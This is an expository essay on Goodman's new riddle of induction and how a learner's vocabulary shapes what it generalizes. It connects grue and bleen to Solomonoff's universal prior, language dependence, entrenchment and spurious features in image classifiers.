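# How the vocabulary a learner uses decides what it generalizes

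## The grue problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to cases not yet observed. A person who has often eaten bread expects the next loaf to be nourishing, and a computer program that has processed thousands of labelled photographs assigns a label to a new one. Both are learners, and each has made only finitely many observations. Many general rules fit those observations but differ on cases not yet observed. The rule that a learner applies to new cases is its generalization.

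The rule a learner infers from its data depends heavily on its vocabulary, meaning the basic predicates, features or variables in which it states its hypotheses. A predicate is an expression that is true or false of a thing, such as "green" or "made of copper". The best-known illustration of this dependence uses an invented colour word, "grue", from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Philosophers call the problem he raised the new riddle of induction, to distinguish it from an older one.

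### Hume's problem and Goodman's

The older problem comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume asked what reasoning leads from "bread of this appearance has always nourished" to "the next such loaf will nourish". In Henderson's reconstruction of the argument, in *The Problem of Induction*, this step presupposes a uniformity principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume found no way to establish this principle. Pure reasoning cannot establish it, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will conform to the past. Hume concluded that custom, or habit, drives the inference.

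Goodman thought this basically correct and saw no point in asking for more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he held that deduction is in the same position. People accept rules of logic because the rules fit the inferences they find valid, and they use the rules to correct particular inferences, until the two agree. The remaining task for induction is to find rules that fit the inductive inferences people accept.

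Some general statements gain support from their instances, and others do not. Observing that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does. In Goodman's example, observing that one man in a room is a third son gives no support to the claim that every man in the room is a third son. The two pairs of sentences have the same grammatical form, so form alone does not explain the difference.

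Hume asked why the past is any guide to the future, while Goodman asked which of the many past regularities to expect to continue. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that Goodman's question remains even if we grant Hume that no expectation about the future is justified, because we would still need to explain why people treat some statements as legitimate conjectures and reject others that the data support equally well.

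### Grue and bleen

Fix some future moment t, say the start of 2030. Goodman's two predicates are then as follows.

- A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
- A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green.

| | Green thing | Blue thing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone examines it before t | grue | bleen |
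| Nobody examines it before t | bleen | grue |

Red things are neither. Suppose that gemologists have examined a thousand emeralds, all before t, and found every one green. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, sets out the argument line by line: emerald 1 is green, emerald 2 is green, and so on to emerald 1000, therefore all emeralds are green. But each of those stones is also grue, since it is green and someone examined it before t. So a second argument has the same form: emerald 1 is grue, emerald 2 is grue, and so on to emerald 1000, therefore all emeralds are grue.

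The two arguments have the same form and rest on the same thousand stones, but their conclusions differ about any emerald first examined after t. It will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. A rule by which instances support generalizations therefore supports both predictions equally. Replacing blue with another colour, or 2030 with another date, produces another predicate and another prediction, and there are endlessly many such replacements.

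Almost everyone would predict green. Goodman calls a predicate "projectible" if its observed instances support the claim that further cases will have it too. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not, but this only names the difference. Hume's uniformity principle does not explain it either, even for someone who accepts the principle without argument. If unexamined emeralds resemble examined ones in being green, they are green, and if they resemble them in being grue, they are blue. Nature cannot be uniform in both respects, and the principle does not specify which one matters.

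### No emerald changes colour

The examination clause in Goodman's definition divides stones into two groups by whether someone examines them before t. It does not describe a stone turning from green to blue at t, as many readers assume. An emerald that a jeweller examined last year and found green is grue, and it can stay both green and grue after t, because it will still be true that someone examined it before t. If all emeralds are grue, those that nobody examines before t are blue, and people happen to come across the green ones first. Kowalenko (2011), in *Reply to Israel on the New Riddle of Induction*, quotes a comparison from an earlier paper by Israel, in which a person might draw all the green marbles from a jar before reaching the blue ones.

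The idea that grue emeralds change colour comes from a variant definition that Barker and Achinstein introduced in 1960. On this variant, a thing is grue at a given moment if it is green and the moment is before t, or if it is blue and the moment is t or later. If all emeralds are grue in that sense, every emerald must change colour at t. Israel held that the variant is a misreading of Goodman and weakens the riddle, since nobody has reason to believe in a simultaneous change without a cause. Kowalenko points out that Goodman used the variant himself, more than once, and that a person for whom the variant predicate was basic would notice no change at t and so would look for no cause. Kowalenko seems right about the variant, but the original definition is more practical for anyone new to the puzzle because it avoids objections about the physics of colour change.

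### Which word mentions a time?

The natural objection to "grue" is that its definition, unlike that of "green", refers to a particular time. The logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap proposed a restriction along these lines. He held that only purely qualitative predicates are fit for induction, which rules out "positional" predicates, whose definitions refer to particular times or places. This restriction would exclude "grue" and also the generalization about third sons, which concerns one particular room.

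Goodman's reply was to run the definitions the other way. Take "grue" and "bleen" as the words that need no definition. Among the things people examine before t, the grue ones are exactly the green ones. Among all other things, the bleen ones are exactly the green ones. Hence:

- A thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is bleen.
- A thing is blue if someone examines it before t and it is bleen, or if nobody examines it before t and it is grue.

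These are the earlier definitions with "green" and "grue" swapped, and "blue" and "bleen" swapped. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their ordinary colour words would find "green" contrived and object that its definition mentions a time. Their objection would be as sound as the English speaker's, because "grue" has to be defined by mentioning a time only in a language where "green" and "blue" are basic. Goodman wrote that "qualitativeness is an entirely relative matter" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*).

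The symmetry can be stated compactly for stones that are either green or blue. Three yes-or-no questions apply to each stone: is it green, is it grue, and does someone examine it before t? The answer to each question is yes exactly when the other two answers match. A stone is therefore grue exactly when the first and third answers match, and green exactly when the second and third match. Because the same rule gives all three answers, it can't be used to tell which property is derived from the other.

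Similarity of colour cannot separate "green" from "grue" without favouring one vocabulary. In our terms, two green emeralds, one examined before t and one not, are alike in colour, while two such grue emeralds are not, since one is green and the other blue. But "alike in colour" is another predicate, and grue speakers have their own version, by which the two grue stones match and the two green ones differ. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, regards this symmetry as the novel part of the riddle. People already knew before Goodman that a pattern can continue in many ways, and without the symmetry "grue" would not have held attention for long. The symmetry gave Goodman an argument against every attempt to disqualify "grue" by its form, since each formal virtue of "green" has a counterpart for "grue". The argument applies only to form. Norton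 denies that the symmetry survives once other facts about the world are considered, and Goodman looked for the difference in the record of how people have used the two words.

### An image classifier with the same difficulty

Rival generalizations can also be stated in ordinary words. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses the running example of a program that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal would label all of these images correctly, and so would one that relies on the background. But the two would label a cow in the desert differently.

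The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls a learning problem underspecified when several features would each allow perfect accuracy on the training set. A feature is a property of the input, such as colour, shape or scale, that a program computes and can use in its output. The textbook adds that the right feature depends on what people will use the program for, which the training images do not reveal. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes training several models on the same data while pushing each to rely on different features. When answering questions about pictures, models could give similar answers while relying on different visual features.

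A labeled photograph of a cow in a desert can decide between the two cow classifiers today, whereas no observation of an emerald made before t can decide between green and grue. But even with that photograph added, other rules still fit all the images, including "go by the animal, except on snow".

### Bias, priors and what a vocabulary can state

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to adopt one rule over others that fit its data equally well. "Bias" is not a criticism here. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) starts from the observation that deductive logic does not force any relationship between seen and unseen data, so every inference from one to the other rests on structural assumptions. A learner without any inductive bias would have no basis for choosing between predictions about a new case.

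In a learner that reasons with probabilities, the bias takes the form of a prior, the probabilities that the learner gives to hypotheses before seeing data. Bayes's rule then shows how little the emeralds contribute:

P(all green | data) / P(all grue | data) = [P(data | all green) / P(data | all grue)] × [P(all green) / P(all grue)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the observations. Given which stones people examined, and that they did so before t, each hypothesis assigns probability 1 to their being green, so the ratio is 1. A learner that initially considered "all emeralds are green" 99 times as probable as "all emeralds are grue" will still do so after seeing a thousand or a million green emeralds before t. These observations may make both hypotheses more probable relative to others, such as the hypothesis that half of all emeralds are red, but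 not relative to each other.

A vocabulary can affect this preference by making a hypothesis impossible to state or by making it longer to state. Grue speakers can say that all emeralds are green, but only at greater length. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the translation, using the time-indexed variant with 1 January 2030 as t: emeralds are grue before that date and bleen afterwards. This is clumsier than "all emeralds are grue", and whether the extra length should count against it is disputed. If grue speakers had no way to say when anyone examined a stone, they could not state the hypothesis at all, because "grue" and "bleen" alone cannot express "green". English would likewise be unable to express "grue" without a way to say when anyone examined a stone.

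A learner's ontology is all the objects, properties and variables in its model of the world. English speakers and grue speakers can share an ontology, including the same stones, dates and acts of examination, and still differ over which colour words are basic. Because of this shared ontology, each group can state the other's hypothesis and give it some prior probability, however small, so either group can change its mind in response to evidence gathered after t.

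A learner that cannot express a hypothesis cannot reach it by seeing more evidence. Suppose a program receives only the average colour of each photograph. It can learn "greenish means cow" from the training images, and a labelled cow in the desert will count against that rule, but a thousand more desert cows will not teach it a rule about the animal's shape.

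## Why a preference for simple hypotheses depends on the language

Goodman argued that the grue problem can't be solved by Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. "All emeralds are grue" is the shorter statement for grue speakers, so they have as much right to call it simpler as we have to call "all emeralds are green" simpler. Computer scientists have an exact way to measure simplicity, which we can use to check whether Goodman was right.

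### Description length and the prior it gives

The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits (binary digits, 0 or 1) in its shortest statement in a given language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with short Python programs. A program that prints 0 forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever is longer because it needs a counter and a test.

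Suppose people record each green emerald as 0 and each blue one as 1, and examine ten of them before t. "All emeralds are green" then predicts 0 forever, and "all emeralds are grue" predicts ten 0s followed by 1s, so green has the shorter program. A grue speaker would instead write 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. In that record, "all emeralds are grue" predicts 0 forever and "all emeralds are green" predicts ten 0s followed by 1s, so grue has the shorter program, even though both programs are still written in Python. Changing the programming language instead of the record can have the same effect, because a program's length depends on which operations are built into the language.

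A learner can turn these lengths into a prior by giving each hypothesis h a probability in proportion to

2^(−L(h)),

where L(h) is the description length of h. Each extra bit halves the prior. If no complete statement in the language is the beginning of another, these numbers add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. When comparing two hypotheses, only the difference in length matters. A hypothesis that is 20 bits shorter than its rival starts out 2^20 times as probable, or about a million times.

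### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff extended this prior to every pattern that a computer can produce. His construction uses a universal language, a programming language in which one can write any program, including an interpreter for any other programming language. The length of the shortest program that outputs a string x is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x). Solomonoff's universal prior adds up a contribution from every program that could have produced the data:

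M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where each program counts only up to the last bit that the computer must read to produce x. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, describes M(x) as the probability that a computer's output begins with x when its program consists of random bits. The prior combines Occam's razor with a principle that Hutter attributes to Epicurus, which is to keep every hypothesis that is consistent with the data.

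A learner with this prior eventually predicts any computable sequence well. Its error at each step is 1 minus the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Hutter shows that for a sequence whose shortest program has K bits, these errors add up to at most about 0.69 × K, however long the sequence runs.

The universal prior also solves a problem with an older method. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains the problem using ravens. Suppose a learner starts by treating every possible proportion of black ravens, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. "All ravens are black" is then one point among infinitely many, so it has probability zero, and no number of black ravens can raise it. If the learner instead puts half of the prior on "all ravens are black", a hundred black ravens raise its probability to about 99%. The universal prior gives some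 positive probability to every proportion that a program can compute, so observing black ravens can support "all ravens are black". Observing emeralds can likewise support "all emeralds are green", but it can also support "all emeralds are grue".

### The invariance theorem and the no-free-lunch theorems

There are infinitely many universal languages, and each has its own universal prior. The standard answer to this worry is the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

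|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof is that any program in B can run in A with an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it. If the interpreter takes 5,000 bits, then anything with a 200-bit program in B has a program of at most 5,200 bits in A. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. The constant depends on the two languages but not on x, so for long enough strings it is small compared with the total length.

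In their basic form, the no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners do equally well on unseen cases if we average over every possible continuation of the data with equal weight. If the next emerald may be green or blue, for example, a learner that predicts green and one that predicts blue are each right in one of the two cases. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, takes this to mean that every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, which makes it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others.

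Hutter replies that these theorems do not apply to the universal prior because it spreads probability evenly over programs rather than over sequences. Sequences with short programs therefore get more weight. This is correct, but the bias now comes from the choice of language, which determines which sequences have short programs.

### Two learners with different languages

Suppose two learners both use the prior 2^(−length) and consider only the green and grue hypotheses. In learner A's language, "all emeralds are green" takes 10 bits and "all emeralds are grue" takes 30. In learner B's language, the lengths are reversed. Learner A therefore starts with odds of 2^20 to 1 in favour of green, and learner B starts with the same odds in favour of grue. Suppose also that the instrument that measures colour records a green stone as blue, or a blue one as green, one time in ten.

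Each record made before t is equally probable under both hypotheses, even if recording errors are possible. Both learners therefore keep their starting odds until t.

For emeralds first examined after t, a record of "green" has probability 0.9 if all emeralds are green and 0.1 if all emeralds are grue. By Bayes's rule, each such record multiplies the odds of green over grue by 9. Learner B starts with those odds at 1 to 1,048,576. Six green records in a row multiply them by only 531,441, but seven multiply them by 4,782,969, so Learner B needs seven in a row to favour green.

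| Green records in a row after t | Learner B's odds, green to grue | Probability B gives to the next record being "green" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 10% |
| 5 | 1 to 18 | 14% |
| 6 | 1 to 2 | 37% |
| 7 | 4.6 to 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 41 to 1 | 88% |

Learner B wrongly expects a record of "blue" for each of those seven emeralds, while learner A is right every time. A record of "blue" divides the odds by 9, so one more green record is needed to cancel it. If all emeralds are in fact green but there are occasional recording errors, learner B needs about nine emeralds on average. The number needed grows in proportion to the gap between the languages, so if the descriptions differed by 1,000 bits instead of 20, learner B would need 316 green records in a row.

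### What the constant leaves open

The invariance theorem guarantees that the gap between two given languages is finite, so enough evidence can overcome it. But only observations that the hypotheses predict differently count as such evidence. Seven emeralds first examined after t are enough to make learner B switch hypotheses, while a million examined before t have no effect. The theorem therefore doesn't help a jeweller who has to decide before t whether to order stones for delivery afterwards.

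Hutter's limit on total error has the same gap. It restricts how much error a learner accumulates over an infinite sequence, but not when the errors occur, and Hutter notes that it gives no guarantee about the next observation. Learner B's errors come immediately after t, when green and grue first lead to different predictions.

*Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from algorithmic probability, discusses a similar case. One test returns yes if the last bit of an observer's record is 1. A second test does the same until the record reaches some very large length N, and after that returns yes if the last bit is 0. A record shorter than N that has always given yes on the first test has also always given yes on the second. A theorem in the paper implies that a run of yes answers will probably continue, which seems to support both the prediction that the bits will still be 1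 after N and the prediction that they will be 0. The paper's solution is that the theorem applies only to records that are long enough. This removes the contradiction but doesn't tell an observer with a short record which prediction to bet on.

Neth distinguishes "natural" universal machines from "gruesome" ones. On a natural machine, the program for an endless sequence of 0s is shorter than the program for some 0s followed by 1s, while on a gruesome machine it is longer. Neth argues that without a reason to prefer the natural machine, Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to expect another 0 after a long run of them.

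It also matters whether we choose the languages before or after the data. If we fix two languages and then let a sequence grow, the difference in description length between the two languages, divided by the length of the sequence, shrinks towards zero. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the languages, the difference "can be literally anything", as Sterkenburg writes.

### Choosing a language to fit a conclusion

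*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) develops this point into a series of theorems. In this framework, a hypothesis is an infinite sequence of observations that some program can generate, and a description language is a computable rule that pairs finite strings with such sequences. The learner starts with the prior based on description length, removes each hypothesis that the data contradict, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

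One theorem is that the relative probabilities of the hypotheses in any finite set depend entirely on the choice of language. We can rank any hypothesis first by taking an existing language and reassigning its shortest strings so that the shortest one describes that hypothesis. Reassigning finitely many strings takes a finite list of instructions, so the result is still a computable universal language. We can use the same method to put any finite set of hypotheses in any order.

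So a choice of language can outweigh any finite amount of data. After a thousand green emeralds, we can list some hypotheses that still fit and choose a language in which our favourite among them is the shortest by as many bits as we like. This does not contradict the invariance theorem, because we choose the language after seeing the data. A learner that committed to the same language beforehand could still switch to another hypothesis when evidence arrived that distinguished between them. Muhlstein likewise treats it as a fallacy to pick a hypothesis after the fact to suit a desired prediction. The theorem is a problem for anyone who hopes simplicity can justify choosing one language over another.

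Muhlstein argues that no language is simpler than the rest. If we take a universal language as the standard, describing any other language in it requires an interpreter, so the standard comes out as the simplest. The same happens whichever universal language we choose. Languages therefore cannot be ranked by their own measures of length, though the argument doesn't rule out ranking them by something else.

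Muhlstein thinks that a learner's sense of simplicity comes from earlier learning, either by the learner itself or by the people who designed it. For example, a researcher could fit data with a straight line, y = Ax + b, or with a parabola of fixed width, y = x² + Ax + b. Both have two adjustable numbers and are equally complex by the usual measures. Each will predict some data better than the other, and the researcher chooses between them using what earlier experience suggests about the source of the data.

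### Averaging over all computers

If there is no reason to prefer one language, a learner might average over all of them and give strange ones little weight. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to construct such an average. The paper begins with an extreme case of language dependence. On an ordinary universal computer, a string s of a million random bits almost certainly has no short program, so its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second computer outputs s whenever its input is 0. If the input begins with 1, it ignores the 1 and treats the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer is also universal, but on it s has a probability of more than one half.

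Müller noticed that one of the two computers is much easier to imitate than the other. The strange computer can imitate the ordinary one if we add a single 1 to the input, but the ordinary computer needs all of s, about a million bits, to imitate the strange one. This suggests that unnatural computers are generally hard to imitate.

To turn this into a set of weights, Müller imagined a random walk among universal computers. At each step, the current computer receives a random bit and then behaves like a different computer. Strange computers should come up rarely on this walk. If the proportion of time spent at each computer became stable in the long run, those proportions could serve as weights for the average, without the need to choose a starting language.

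Müller proved that the walk does not settle into stable proportions. He constructed an endless chain of universal computers in which the walk passes from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, then with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of all these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at the first computer has at least about a 29% chance of following the chain forever, which rules out stable proportions.

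Stable proportions exist for some restricted collections of computers. But we can rename the outputs of all the computers in any such collection by a fixed computable rule, and the renamed collection also has stable proportions. Müller compares this to describing a box of gas, where one person might list the positions of the particles first and another their velocities. Switching from green and blue to grue and bleen is the same sort of renaming, because it exchanges 0 and 1 in every entry of the emerald record after t.

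Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a computer must fail because of this ambiguity. The proofs cover the random-walk method, and Müller argues informally that the conclusion extends to all other methods. The informal argument is convincing for any method that considers only strings and programs, since renaming preserves everything such a method can use. It does not exclude methods that use facts about what the strings describe. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* proposes such a method, which combines simplicity with measurement and is one of the approaches based on objective differences between green and grue.

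### Background knowledge

Defenders of universal induction accept the dependence on language but think it does little harm. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, lists grue among the problems that Solomonoff's theory arguably overcomes, but grants that the arguments probably won't yet convince the scientific world.

One of these arguments, from the 2007 paper, is that the universal prior hardly changes under renaming. If a short program translates one vocabulary into another, the prior of each hypothesis changes by at most a constant factor. That bound is correct, but the factor can be large enough to reverse odds of a million to one, as it is in the two-language example.

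Hutter also concedes that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary. He proposes that the learner instead start with all of our scientific knowledge, written as one long string, and treat the observations of emeralds as a continuation of it. With that much data, reasonable languages should give similar predictions.

This helps with languages that have already led to wrong predictions. If a language favoured a version of "grue" with t in the year 2000, emeralds first examined since then would have corrected it. But if t is still in the future, all our scientific records come from before t, and "green" and "grue" apply to exactly the same stones in them. A learner whose language has "grue" built in can summarize those records without defining "green". Background knowledge, such as the wavelengths of light that emeralds reflect, would favour "green" only if it gave "green" a shorter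 definition than "grue". Even then, we could rename the wavelengths in the same way as the colours.

In the 2009 paper, Hutter calls identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

### How description length grows

Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* proposes a different way to compare languages. The comparison uses a family of learning problems in which a single case, such as one photograph, takes n bits to specify. It measures how many bits each language needs to express the longest hypothesis in the family, and how fast that number grows as n increases.

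Vocabulary usually has little effect on how fast description length grows. Someone whose language lacks "green" can define it once in terms of "grue" and "bleen", which adds only a fixed amount to the length. Aaronson compares this to a programming language that has no multiplication but has the odd built-in function 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A sensible programmer would use the function to define multiplication and then forget about it. If description length grows in proportion to n² in one such language, it will not grow exponentially in another. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", which matters less as learning problems become more complicated.

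The exception is when the languages differ in what they can express. If one language allows expressions nested to any depth and the other only to depth two, some hypotheses may be exponentially longer in the second. Aaronson compares this to a person who has never heard of differential equations. Newton's mechanics would seem no simpler to that person than Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, because both would appear as huge tables of numbers. Renaming predicates does not remove such a difference, so the difference gives an objective reason to prefer one language for a given family of problems.

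Green and grue do not differ in this way, because each language can define the other's words. The growth argument also concerns the extra length as a fraction of the total, whereas the prior depends on the extra length itself. Suppose a scientific theory takes a million bits to state, and its "green" and "grue" versions differ in length by 20 bits. Those 20 bits are a tiny fraction of the total, but they make the shorter version about a million times as probable as the longer one. Aaronson accepts that the choice of vocabulary could matter for predicting the colour of future emeralds, and thinks "green" suits the world better than "grue" for reasons that have more to do with the world than with human concepts.

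### What a universal predictor achieves

Sterkenburg sees little support for Occam's razor in the universal prior's convergence guarantee. The prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1, whenever a computable process generates the data. But the proof requires only that every computable hypothesis has some positive weight, not that shorter hypotheses have more. A prior that made "all emeralds are grue" a million times as probable as "all emeralds are green" would have the same guarantee.

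The guarantee also has a drawback, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. This follows from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Carnap's programme for a logic of induction. Suppose that a computer program could learn to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. We could then use the program to build a sequence that it fails to learn. At each step, we run the program to find the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1, and write down a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This procedure is computable, so the program should learn the resulting sequence. Yet it never gives more than even odds to the symbol that comes next, which contradicts our assumption.

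Solomonoff's predictor avoids the contradiction because it is not computable. A program can produce approximations that eventually settle on the right prediction, but it can never determine how close the current one is. Any real learner has to stop at some point and so loses the guarantee.

This also weakens the standard answer to language dependence. Neth points out that defenders of Solomonoff's theory answer two objections separately. They say that different priors converge with more data when critics object that the prior depends on a language, and that computable approximations exist when critics object that nobody can compute the prior. But two computable approximations do not always converge with each other, so the differences between languages are certain to disappear only for predictors that no computer can run.

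Sterkenburg doubts that there is much content in the advice that real learners should treat the universal prior as an ideal to approximate. For any computable prediction method, however poor, we can choose a universal language that makes it count as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. The advice is therefore useful only with a further reason to prefer some languages over others, and Sterkenburg regards such a reason as an argument for a particular inductive bias. The same applies to neural networks, which a later section examines. Some researchers have compared their preference for simple functions to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg recommends identifying a learning method's bias and asking what kinds of data it suits.

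## Entrenchment: past use as the judge of predicates

Goodman based his own solution on how predicates have been used, not on their simplicity. In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he proposed that "green" is projectible because people have often made predictions with it, while hardly anyone has made predictions with "grue". He called this record of past use "entrenchment".

### How one hypothesis overrides another

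Goodman's rules cover hypotheses of the form "all Fs are Gs". Such a hypothesis is supported if people have found some Fs that are G, unviolated if they have found no Fs that are not G, and unexhausted if some Fs remain unexamined. People "actually project" a hypothesis when they adopt it after finding some positive instances and before examining all the rest. Each time they do so, the predicates in the hypothesis become more entrenched, even if the hypothesis later proves false.

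Dorst (2014) stresses in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate applies to, not to the word itself. If the French word "vert" applies to the same things as "green", then predictions made with "vert" add to the entrenchment of "green".

Two hypotheses conflict if they make incompatible predictions about the same case. One hypothesis overrides the other if one of its two predicates is much better entrenched than the corresponding predicate in the other hypothesis, and its second predicate is at least as well entrenched as its counterpart.

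1. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both supported, by the same thousand stones.
2. Both are unviolated, because every stone is green and also grue.
3. Both are unexhausted, as long as some emeralds remain unexamined.
4. They conflict about emeralds that nobody examines before t.
5. Both use the predicate "emerald", so only the colour words differ. "Green" has a far longer record than "grue", so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one.

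The rules compare both predicates because an invented noun can cause the same problem as an invented colour word. Let an "emeruby" be an emerald examined before t or a ruby not examined before t. Every emeruby examined so far has been green, which supports the hypothesis "all emerubies are green". That hypothesis predicts that rubies not examined before t are green, so it conflicts with "all rubies are red". "Red" and "green" are about equally entrenched, but "ruby" is much better entrenched than "emeruby", so "all rubies are red" overrides "all emerubies are green".

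These rules give the prediction that almost everyone makes, without requiring "green" to have a simple definition. This is an advantage if, as *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests, many ordinary words need grue-like definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental to reality. But the same rules would favour "grue" in a community that had used it to make predictions for centuries.

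### New predicates and overhypotheses

Scientists regularly introduce predicates that nobody has projected before, and Goodman did not want to exclude them all. He therefore let a new predicate inherit entrenchment from a "parent", a predicate that applies to classes of things, including the class the new predicate picks out. For example, "bagful of marbles" applies to many collections of marbles, including the marbles in bag B, so it is a parent of "marble in bag B". People have often made predictions about bagfuls of things, so the new predicate inherits some entrenchment. Inherited entrenchment matters only when the predicates being compared have about equal records of their own.

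Parent predicates also let evidence about some cases support a hypothesis about others. In Goodman's example, someone empties several bags from a stack of bags of marbles and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. A single black marble drawn from a new bag then seems to be good evidence that all the marbles in it are black, because the emptied bags support a more general hypothesis, that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour. Goodman called this an "overhypothesis" of "all the marbles in the new bag are black", because it replaces "marble in the new bag" with its parent predicate "bagful in the stack", and "black" with its parent "uniform in colour".

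A supported overhypothesis makes the hypotheses under it more projectible. If the emptied bags had each held marbles of mixed colors, the overhypothesis that the bags in the stack are mixed would have made "all the marbles in the new bag are black" less projectible.

### New words and ties between old ones

Critics often object that these rules favour old words over better new ones. But a new word for a familiar class has that class's entrenchment from the start, and other new predicates can inherit some entrenchment. Old predicates also have an advantage only when two hypotheses conflict, and only while the evidence fits both.

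The objection still has some force. Suppose that physicists have data only on slow collisions. Within measurement error, the data fit both the hypothesis that collisions conserve momentum as Newton defined it and the hypothesis that they conserve momentum as Einstein's theory defines it. The two hypotheses disagree about particles that move at nearly the speed of light. Newton's predicate has been used for centuries, so the rules select the older hypothesis unless some overhypothesis favours Einstein's. One measurement of a fast collision would violate the older hypothesis, and its entrenchment would no longer matter. The rules therefore delay the better predicate without excluding it, but anyone who has to predict the fast collision before that measurement gets the wrong answer.

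Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that the theory does not solve the riddle, and presented counterexamples to the theory as a whole and to particular parts it needs. Goodman revised the rules in 1970 with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler, and he and Joseph Ullian later answered a series of attacks by Andrzej Zabludowski. Creath raised a further obstacle in *A Query on Entrenchment* but granted that Goodman's side had defended the theory ingeniously.

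Even if those defences succeed, entrenchment cannot decide between two familiar predicates. In the photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, "every picture of a camel has the label 'camel'" and "every picture taken on grass has the label 'cow'" are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, but they conflict about a picture of a camel on grass. "Camel" and "grass" both have long records of past use, so neither hypothesis overrides the other. Goodman could reasonably say that nobody should project either one until there is more evidence, but an image classifier has to give the picture some label.

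### Describing a habit and justifying it

Many philosophers object that entrenchment describes our habits without justifying them. Dorst distinguishes identifying the acceptable inductive inferences from explaining why we are entitled to rely on them, and notes that Goodman did not recognize the second as a separate task. Goodman thought that agreement between the rules and the inferences people accept was enough to justify them. Philosophers later named this method "reflective equilibrium", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

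Critics also ask why the entrenched predicates should happen to be the right ones. Goodman answered that "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones". He rejected W. V. Quine's suggestion that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that suits nature, partly because green and grue would have been equally useful to our ancestors.

This position is consistent, but it gives no reason to expect that predictions made with entrenched predicates will come true. Dorst shows that we cannot even use Goodman's rule to defend it against a grue-like rival. Call a hypothesis "protoprojectible" before t if it is projectible, and from t onward if it is unprojectible. So far, everything that supports "entrenched hypotheses are projectible" has equally supported "entrenched hypotheses are protoprojectible", but the second claim implies that we should stop relying on entrenched hypotheses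 at t. We could reply that "projectible" is the better entrenched word, but then we would be assuming the rule we are trying to defend. Dorst does not think this is a crippling problem for Goodman.

### Which class have people been projecting?

Dorst develops a different objection much further, using a puzzle Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. Suppose a person has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines "quus" as an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both operations. When asked for 68 plus 57, the person says 125, and a sceptic asks what makes this the right answer, since the person may have meant quus all along.

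The person might appeal to a rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, combining them and counting the result. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" too. Perhaps by "count" the person has always meant "quount". Quounting gives the same results as counting, except that it gives 5 for any heap made by combining two heaps when at least one of them had 57 or more marbles. The sceptic can reinterpret the words of any further rule in the same way.

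Dorst applies this to entrenchment. To find out how well entrenched the class of green things is, we need to know that people have used "green" for that class. But everything people have examined and correctly called green before t is also grue. A parent who teaches a child the word by pointing at grass and Christmas trees is also pointing at grue things. The word's history is therefore consistent with people having projected the class of grue things all along.

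Goodman could answer that every explanation has to assume something, and that we can assume what people mean by their words. Dorst replies that this is arbitrary, because Goodman's arguments cast the same doubt on the classes that people use as on the classes that matter in nature. Appealing to one's own use of "green" does not help either, because Goodman rejected every proposed difference between "green" and "grue" except entrenchment. That leaves nothing to make it true that a person's past uses were of one predicate and not the other.

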